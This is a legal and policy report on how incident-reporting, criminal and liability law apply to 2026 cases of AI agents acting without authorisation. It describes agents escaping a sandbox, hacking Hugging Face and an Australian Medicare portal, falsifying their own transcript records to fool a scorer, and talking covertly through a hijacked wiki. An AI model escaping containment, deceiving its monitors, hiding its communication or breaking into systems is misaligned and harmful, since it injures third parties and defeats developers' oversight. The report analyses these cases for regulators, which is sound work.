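In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigation, published on 26 August, provided some evidence that they had. Agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. However, these were all small trials, mostly meant to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents still arguably deceived the developer, since OpenAI's staff would rely on the same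 transcripts to find out what had happened.

The deception must also have been a means of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents clearly got past OpenAI's network controls, but mainly by exploiting software flaws. The falsified records are better evidence of deception, but a prosecutor would have to connect them to the escape.

People disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception or an attack on another company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". On the broader reading, a developer would not have to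 report deception in any test of dangerous abilities, even if the deception was unexpected.

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But the condition depends on what the incident demonstrates, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The Act doesn't define "materially", so a regulator could reasonably have decided that the risk had materially increased, and a developer that it had not.

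The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the Office added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke two weeks before the evidence of falsified records came out, and no court has interpreted the definition. Other developers are still likely to rely on the Office's view when deciding whether to report similar incidents.

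A report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked the attack to its models. The state's public records law does not apply to such reports. The report would have given the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July had already covered most of these details, so the narrow definition kept little information about this attack from the public, though it matters more when a company prefers not to disclose an incident.

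### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

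The Hugging Face attack does not clearly meet this definition either. Hugging Face kept running, and the public accounts do not describe serious damage to property. If the five customer datasets contained personal data, access to them might have violated fundamental rights.

The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft covers high-risk systems, whose providers report to national authorities. The draft is therefore only indirect evidence of how the AI Office would treat a general-purpose model.

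The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more relevant and uses a wider reading of the Act's definition, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents had broken into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems, and both could count as breaches.

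Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market.

One possible reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. But OpenAI had intended an isolated test, so this argument reads the text too broadly. The better reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of that model. It did a small share of the activity, including running code on one of Hugging Face's servers. The AI Office could argue that OpenAI had to report at least that part, though OpenAI could answer that the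 version in the test lacked the safeguards of the commercial one.

| | State definition | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026 | California only | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August |
| Reportable without actual harm | Deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Cybersecurity breaches, under the Code |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Doubtful |
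| Deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York | Without undue delay; under the Code, five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

### The report OpenAI did file

The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report, but about a different case. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message each other for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

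Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the company filed the report or which duty it was meant to fulfil, so its reasons can only be inferred. Nobody has shown that the wiki incident caused measurable harm, so OpenAI had a good argument under the Act's definition for not reporting it. But by signing the Code, the company promised more than the Act requires. In its guidance, OpenAI tells customers that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with the Act and the Code.

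The Commission's new powers probably also had an effect. Since August, it has been able to fine providers for giving incomplete information as well as for breaching their main duties. For a company that the AI Office will supervise for years, filing an unnecessary report is less trouble than defending a missing one. California can also fine a large developer for failing to report, but the maximum fine is much lower, and state officials had said that no report was due for Hugging Face.

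The Next Web notes that a provider cannot report an incident it has not noticed, however the law defines incidents. None of OpenAI's monitoring had caught the agents' use of the wiki.

### Models in internal use

Both main incidents happened inside a developer's research programme. Developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, and Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their research. A developer may also run internal models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July, so the riskiest use of a model can come before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

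Klonick (2026) writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to internal deployment. SB 53 is a partial exception because its duty to report critical safety incidents and the regular risk summaries that O'Melveny describes both cover internal use. But a summary of expected risks need not describe a break-in that has already happened.

California's law applies to internal models but leaves out most of the incidents they are likely to cause. The EU's Code covers more kinds of incident, but the Act may not apply to internal models. An attack by an unreleased model that injures nobody can therefore fall outside both. Widening the EU's definition of a serious incident would not help unless the EU's rules also covered models that are not yet on the market.

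### Was it just poor containment?

Some security experts attribute the incident more to OpenAI than to its models. Klonick quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". In Klonick's view, OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, built a faulty sandbox and exposed another company to harm, then described the failure in a way that advertised its models' capabilities. Klonick would respond as one would to any firm that neglects safety, with outside audits, security standards for tests, liability for harm to others and mandatory incident reports.

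OpenAI's report has since supported much of the view Klonick put forward in July. Many agents shared one set of credentials for the package server, so they could write messages there without exploiting any flaw. Staff let the test continue after the alert in June, and the tests resumed two days after the company discovered that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

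Poor containment does not explain everything. The agents found flaws that the server's maker did not know about, so even careful administrators could not have repaired them. Küsters also points out that removing the first message board did not solve the problem, because a model trained while agents were using it soon built another. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". Both views can be right, since the models were unusually capable attackers and OpenAI was slow to react to signs that they were attacking.

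Under the state laws, an incident in which nobody is hurt is reportable only if the model deceived its developer. The more a developer can attribute an escape to its own badly built sandbox, the weaker the case for a mandatory report, even though regulators would want to know about that flaw.

### California sues under older laws

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* takes much the same view as Klonick. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

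The state relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Neither law requires the state to prove that a model deceived its developer or that anyone was injured.

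The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what its own report describes. The nuisance claim is less certain, because the known damage from the July attack fell mainly on one company. The state argues that the attack was part of a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and its agents had also attacked databases of code that many applications depend on.

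The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if it counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, because SB 53 gives no official the power to impose one.

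OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and said the company had dealt constructively with the Attorney General. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

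The suit shows that an incident can fall outside the frontier law's reporting rule and still have legal consequences. Hugging Face also reported a crime, although it is unclear how computer intrusion laws apply to an attack that no human intended. But these laws mostly take effect after an incident and depend on someone discovering it. In this case, the Attorney General could start from a public disclosure.

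### The incidents nobody has disclosed

Other developers have had similar problems. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that Mythos did so, and then built a route to the wider internet, which it had not been asked to do. Since the July attack, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents or the German wiki.

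Four advocacy groups sued five developers in November over such cases. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police and that another got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. It also mentions a breach of an Australian government health database by OpenAI's agents. A false tip to the police can waste public resources, and perhaps endanger an innocent person, without coming close to fitting any of the state law's categories.

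Hugging Face noticed an attack on itself, outside researchers found the wiki, and developers disclosed other cases. An incident is likely to remain secret if the victim does not notice it, outsiders cannot see it and the developer does not disclose it. The known cases therefore overrepresent attacks on organisations with good security teams and incidents at developers that investigate and publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

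California's suit gives a rough idea of how much may be missing from the public record. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua, so at most about a third of the 80 or more it acknowledged to investigators were public. These figures come from the state's allegations and from a company that has published more than most about its failures. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran. A company with ten known incidents might be safer than one with none if it runs more tests or looks harder for problems.

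Lawsuits could make the sample of reported incidents worse. OpenAI published a detailed report and invited outsiders in, and the state is now using OpenAI's failures against it in court. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a similar concern, that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, influenced some of their editorial decisions. Where reporting is voluntary, a developer that sees what happened to OpenAI has a reason to disclose less.

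## Case and legal evidence on AI agents acting across borders

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so one country's authorities could deal with the July attack. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a health data portal in Australia. It was harder to find out what had happened and hold anyone responsible in that case because the company and its records were in the United States while the victim was in Australia.

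### The breach of the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). The article describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

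The most detailed public account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

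According to OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

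OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff read it the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

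The government commissioned a rapid review but has published only its 18 recommendations. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the full report for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He called the direct implications minor and said there was a clear indication that nobody's personal details had been taken. The public evidence for this comes mainly from OpenAI's own review.

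### One action, four legal questions

OpenAI ran the Medicare agent itself, so the case had no outside user. Future cases may involve more countries. Suppose a market researcher in Canada asks an agent to compare prices at private hospitals in Australia. A company in California built the agent, which runs on servers in Ireland. One hospital publishes only part of its price list, so the agent exploits a flaw in the hospital's booking system to get the rest and deletes a week of appointments in the process.

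| Question | Likely answer in this example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whose regulator may investigate? | Australia's for the hospital; California's for the developer; perhaps Ireland's for the data on the servers | Each can compel only people and companies within its reach |
| Whose criminal law applies? | Australia's and probably that of the United States; perhaps Canada's and Ireland's | The main offences require intent |
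| Whose civil law decides compensation? | Probably Australia's, where the harm occurred | The developer may argue that any carelessness took place in California |
| Who can obtain the logs? | The hospital has its own; courts can order the developer, the server company and the user to produce theirs | Foreign requests are slow, and some logs may no longer exist |

These questions can have different answers. An Australian court might apply Australian law to the hospital's claim even if only an American court could make the developer hand over its records. (Whether the Canadian's use of the American model counts as an export is a further question for US law.)

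### Investigating from another country

Australia had no dedicated AI regulator when the breach occurred. Several government bodies carried out the rapid review, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, and Australia's AI Safety Institute. They could examine the government's servers, but they relied heavily on OpenAI to learn what the agent had been asked to do and why it had attacked the portal.

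A parliamentary committee also questioned OpenAI in October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A parliament has little practical power over an executive in California, but Australia had commercial leverage because OpenAI and its competitors want public support there for their data centres and research laboratories. A smaller country would have less leverage, as would Australia over a developer with no plans there.

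Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI was then using its own AI models and about 7,000 dedicated chips to review some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Few regulators could afford a search on that scale, even if OpenAI gave them all the records, so the company under investigation largely determines which incidents its victims hear about.

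Foreign investigators have formal ways to get evidence. Australia can make a mutual assistance request, which asks the American government to collect the evidence on its behalf, though this can take months. Since January 2024, an agreement under the US CLOUD Act has also let Australian investigators order data directly from American communications and cloud providers. The agreement would be of little use here because it covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data has a maximum of two. Australia also cannot use the agreement to target an American company.

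Someone with a case in an Australian court can also ask a US federal court to order a company in its district to produce documents. The judge may refuse or narrow the request, and the applicant has to know enough about the incident to explain which documents they need.

None of this helps if nobody kept the logs. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of its models' transcripts and found no unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems. But it could not say whether its customers had used its models on such systems, because of its "zero data retention" policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Such policies protect confidential business information and patient data, and a general duty to keep every transcript would seriously weaken that protection.

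Even complete logs may be held in different places. *When AI goes rogue*, a commentary by the law firm BTO on an OpenAI incident, points out that different organisations may design, test, host and deploy a system. In the Canadian example, the developer's transcript might show that the agent sent a command, while only the hospital's records would show what the command deleted.

### Criminal intent when nobody ordered the act

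Prosecutors can charge some computer offences committed from abroad. Australia's computer offences apply to conduct abroad if a result of that conduct occurs in Australia, although the Attorney-General must consent before prosecutors charge a foreign company for acts committed wholly overseas. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications.

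Intent is a greater obstacle. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors must prove that a person caused unauthorised access to restricted data, intended to cause it and knew that it was unauthorised. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, discussing similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that intent could be hard to prove when a model acts of its own accord or outside its parameters.

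In the Medicare case, the known instruction was to research medical spending. If OpenAI's staff neither wanted the agent to break in nor knew that it would, they lacked the necessary intent. The agent's own reasoning cannot supply that intent, because software is not a person under Australian or American criminal law. The case would be much easier if someone had told the agent to hack the portal, because that person would have intended the access and used the agent as a tool.

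Under the Australian Code, intending a result includes knowing that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI had this knowledge, because some of its staff had noticed by late May that agents in another part of its research had got online without permission. But knowing that an agent might do something similar is closer to recklessness than to knowing that it will break into a website.

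The Code also lets a court attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. This would allow evidence about weak supervision and ignored warnings. The rule fits less well when no employee committed the offence, and a court might not accept that a poor safety culture makes a program's unexpected act intentional on the company's part.

OpenAI could also argue that the data was not "restricted", because the agent needed no password. The Code defines restricted data as data behind an access control system. The better answer is that a page that lets the public request only certain statistics does control access, and the agent had to exploit a flaw to get further.

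American law leads to a similar result. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. For some offences, prosecutors do not have to prove that the intruder meant to cause damage, but they must still prove that the access was intentional. A victim who sues for compensation under the Act must also prove intent, because the claim depends on someone having violated the Act.

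Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Albanese said in September an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. When reporters asked Albanese in November whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The decision is only weak evidence of a gap in the law, because officials may have lacked evidence or decided that a minor breach was not worth a difficult prosecution.

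The review recommended that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence. The company responsible for developing a model would commit the offence if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions. Australia already uses this approach for foreign bribery, where a company can be guilty if an associate paid a bribe and the company lacked adequate procedures to prevent it. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says the AI offence would be the first of its kind in the world.

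The government has accepted the recommendation, but this commits it only to considering the offence. The proposed wording is also unclear. "Responsible for developing" might leave out a firm that gives another company's model access to its own systems and supervises the model badly. It might or might not include a downstream modifier who removed the safeguards. It would also be hard to judge what counts as reasonable steps while developers disagree on how to contain their most capable agents.

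### Tools in places nobody chose

When engineers connect a company's software to an outside service, they normally choose the supplier in advance. Lawyers can then check where the supplier keeps data and what the contract allows. An agent with open internet access may choose a supplier during a task, and may choose a different one the next time.

Suppose a payroll office in Germany asks an agent to repair a damaged spreadsheet containing the salaries of 5,000 employees. The agent finds a free file-repair website and uploads the spreadsheet. The website runs on servers in India, so the agent has moved personal data outside the EU without anyone in the office choosing to send it there or knowing that it had left.

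EU data protection law already covers such transfers. A company that sends personal data to a country whose data protection the EU has not found adequate usually needs safeguards, such as standard contract terms with the recipient. The payroll office has no contract with the website, but it would probably still be responsible for the transfer because it decided to use the agent and supplied the data. However, the law's checks assume that someone knows the destination before the data leaves.

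Small risks can add up over a long task. If an agent uses 20 outside services and each has a 5 percent chance of being in a country that the company has not assessed, the chance of at least one transfer to such a country is 64 percent. This assumes that the choices are independent. An agent that reuses the same few services would run a lower risk.

An agent's actions can cross borders in the same way. The Medicare agent turned to a second Australian agency after failing at the first. If it had turned to New Zealand's health ministry instead, a choice it made during its research would have involved another country's police and courts.

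A company can limit an agent to approved services in approved countries. The network has to enforce this limit for it to be reliable, because an agent may ignore or misunderstand a written instruction. The limit makes the agent less useful for open-ended research, and it can still fail if an approved service passes the data on. Detailed records of each outside connection would at least show afterwards where the data went.

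### The case for relying on existing law

Courts have long dealt with harm from things that act unpredictably, including animals and complex machines. In a negligence claim, a judge asks whether the people who built or used an AI agent owed the victim a duty of care, whether they took reasonable precautions, and whether their failure caused the harm. The judge does not need to know what the agent wanted or whether it can want anything. Courts also have long-established rules on conflict of laws, which determine whose law applies in a cross-border case. If existing law already makes the right people pay, a special regime for agents could add confusion and give companies new exceptions to exploit.

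In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that examines how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. It starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. People and companies must therefore bear responsibility, under ordinary principles such as negligence. The statement is persuasive rather than binding, and it concerns the private law of England and Wales.

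California has gone further by statute. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no compute threshold, so it also applies to downstream modifiers whom the state's frontier law probably leaves out. If the Australian hospital brought its claim under California law, a developer could not defeat it just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

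The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to claim against the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

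These rules rebut the objection that nobody is legally responsible for an autonomous agent, but they are less helpful to a victim who has to win a case. AB 316 removes one defence, but a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim's poor security contributed to it. The EU directive protects individuals rather than companies or government agencies, and mainly covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Services Australia could not have used such a law to recover the cost of an investigation.

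Developers will probably find it harder to dispute foreseeability. Before 2026, a developer could plausibly say that nobody expected a research agent to hack a government website. Now that the Medicare and Hugging Face attacks have been publicly reported, a court is likely to expect developers to plan for such behaviour.

Australian courts generally apply the law of the place where a wrong occurred, but the parties could still dispute where that was. In *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), the High Court treated American accountants' alleged negligence as having occurred in Missouri, where they worked, even though their client suffered losses in Australia. OpenAI could similarly argue that any careless testing took place in California. If that argument succeeded, the hospital or agency would still have a law to rely on, but it would be California's.

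In the Medicare case, there was little for a civil court to compensate, because the direct damage was small and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses such as staff time. OpenAI instead apologised and committed funding to improve cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A victim with less political influence could not count on a similar offer.

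### Missing law and law that is hard to enforce

The clearest gap is the lack of a criminal offence for developers whose serious carelessness lets an agent break into a computer without anyone intending it. Closing this gap requires legislation, because even if better police cooperation gave investigators every log, they could still be unable to prove intent. Legislators might reasonably decide that civil penalties are enough when the harm is minor.

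The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but an agent that researches prices or medical spending would usually not count as high-risk. Requiring companies to record only an agent's outside connections and commands could preserve useful evidence without storing every customer's conversation.

Compensation is different because negligence law already applies in all four countries in the hospital example. The hospital's problem is the cost of identifying the developer, obtaining evidence from abroad and proving fault. If the deleted appointments cost the hospital $40,000, suing in California might cost more than the hospital could win. Another statute declaring developers responsible would do little to make suing worthwhile. Faster access to evidence or a cheaper claims process would help more.

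Penalties are also harder to collect across borders. California's courts can recognise a foreign judgment for compensation, but the state's recognition statute excludes fines. The Australian government intends to introduce legislation for a new regulator in 2027. That regulator could still put pressure on OpenAI through the company's Australian business, but it would have much less power over a foreign developer with no customers or assets in Australia.

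## Case histories from finance, medicine, chemicals and food

Governments have published few full investigations of AI incidents. Older industries have a longer record because major disasters often led to public inquiries, some of which traced the harm partly to how regulators had divided their work. Four American cases involved several regulators. Two other cases, one in British banking and one in American aviation, involved failures by a single main regulator.

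### AIG's credit default swaps

Before 2008, American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organisation, with more than $1 trillion in assets. State insurance departments supervised its American insurers, and foreign regulators supervised those abroad. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks, supervised the parent company because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets when the Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) testified to Congress, about a thousandth of the whole group's assets before the crisis.

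The risk came from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. Swaps closely resemble insurance, but a federal law of 2000 exempted them from regulation by the securities and futures agencies, and state insurance departments could not regulate them either. AIG therefore did not have to hold the reserves that an insurer would need. The subsidiary operated largely from London, but European regulators accepted American supervision as equivalent in January 2007 and then mostly left the subsidiary to the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government’s Exit Strategy* (2010).

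Many of the swaps covered securities backed by American mortgages. When the securities lost value, AIG had to post cash collateral, and cuts to its credit rating increased the amount required. About 44,000 contracts were involved, but 125 of them caused most of the damage. The subsidiary lost $11.5 billion in 2007, twice what it had earned from 1994 to 2006. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued AIG with an $85 billion loan, and total government support later reached $182 billion. The government had recovered all of this plus $22.7 billion by December 2012, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* (2012).

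Sources disagree about whether the OTS lacked authority or failed to use it. Its former director, John Reich, said the subsidiary had slipped through a regulatory gap and compared his agency's position to "a gnat on an elephant". *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, rejects that excuse. The OTS had sought recognition in Europe as the supervisor of the whole group, and it did examine the subsidiary. In July 2007 it concluded that the risk from the swaps was too small to measure and postponed a closer review, a week before Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral.

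The law let the OTS restrict the parent company's activities if they seriously threatened the savings bank, which looked healthy until the end. An examiner who followed that test could miss a danger to everyone else.

More regulation might not have saved AIG. The Panel thought a more coherent regulatory structure would probably not have prevented the build-up of risk, since AIG's own managers did not understand the risk. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the Inquiry Commission, argued that the Commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the wider crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). AIG also lost heavily on a programme that state regulators did oversee, which lent out its insurers' securities and invested the cash received in mortgage bonds. Texas regulators discovered the problem in mid-2007 and told the OTS that November, but the OTS did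 not follow up. The states had AIG shrink the programme, but too slowly, from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 abolished the OTS, brought most swaps under federal regulation and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Council can designate a large non-bank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve. In July 2012, two years after the Act passed, the inspector general for the bailout programme wrote in *AIG Remains in TARP* that nobody would know how AIG would be regulated until the designations began.

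The Council designated AIG and three other companies in 2013 and 2014, but none is still designated, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial agencies, found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. Officials explained that no company was being considered and that other committees were monitoring risks. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter. The Council is rewriting its guidance on designations and had not finished as of July, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026).

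The new swap rules closed the legal gap, though parts of them came late. Firms did not have to report swaps based on individual shares to the new data repositories until November 2021, eight months after the investment firm Archegos collapsed and several banks lost about $10 billion on such swaps. The designation power is harder to judge, because its disuse could mean that no company has posed a similar risk or that the Council is reluctant to act.

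### The New England Compounding Center

Pharmacists sometimes mix a drug for a particular patient, for example to leave out an ingredient the patient is allergic to. This is called compounding. State pharmacy boards regulate compounding as part of pharmacy practice, while the FDA regulates drug manufacturers.

Some pharmacies had begun making large batches of drugs without individual prescriptions and selling them in other states. *Drug Compounding* (2013), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found no agreement on whether this was pharmacy or manufacturing. In one survey, 92 percent of hospitals used sterile compounded drugs, and 77 percent of those bought some from outside pharmacies. Two federal appeals courts had disagreed about a law on compounding, so the FDA's powers varied by region. Between 2002 and 2012, the FDA had to obtain 11 warrants to enter facilities that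 challenged its authority to inspect them.

In 2012, the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts shipped about 17,000 vials of a contaminated steroid to 23 states. By 1 July 2013, 749 people injected with it had developed fungal meningitis or other infections, and 61 of them had died.

Investigators disagreed about who was to blame. House Republicans faulted the FDA for failing to act on years of complaints about the company, according to the Associated Press' *FDA Had Many Complaints on Massachusetts Pharmacy* (2013). House Democrats surveyed all 50 states and found that most did not track or routinely inspect compounding pharmacies, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed. The company's co-owner, Barry Cadden, had been named to a state task force on compounding in 2002, according to Claims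 Journal (2012).

These accounts are compatible. The unclear law made it harder for the FDA to act, because each inspection could lead to a court case, and Buzbee's theory predicts that an agency in that position will hold back. But the complaints gave the FDA a reason to act, and the 11 warrants show that it could inspect despite a refusal.

Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013. It settled the conflict between the courts and created a category of "outsourcing facilities". These may make large batches without prescriptions if they register with the FDA, meet manufacturing standards and accept regular inspections. Registration is voluntary, but unregistered pharmacies may compound only for individual patients.

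The Act made it much clearer who is responsible for a large compounder, but its effect on safety is less certain. APIC's *GAO report notes challenges with implementation of drug compounding law* summarises a follow-up audit in which states still reported difficulties and there was little information on the volume of compounded drugs. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a fall in reported infections would reflect safer drugs or fewer doses.

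### The explosion in West, Texas

Three federal agencies had some responsibility for fertiliser warehouses such as the one in the town of West. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to prevent chemical accidents that could harm the public. The Department of Homeland Security ran a programme to protect chemical sites from terrorists (GAO, *Chemical Safety*, 2014).

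The warehouse stored ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can explode in a fire. Neither the EPA's accident prevention rules nor OSHA's rules on hazardous processes adequately covered the chemical, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2016), which reports the US Chemical Safety Board's findings. An older OSHA standard did regulate its storage. But investigators found no evidence that OSHA had ever cited the company under that standard, and people in the industry often did not realise that it applied to them, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016). The company should also have reported its stock to Homeland Security but had not, and the department did not know the site existed.

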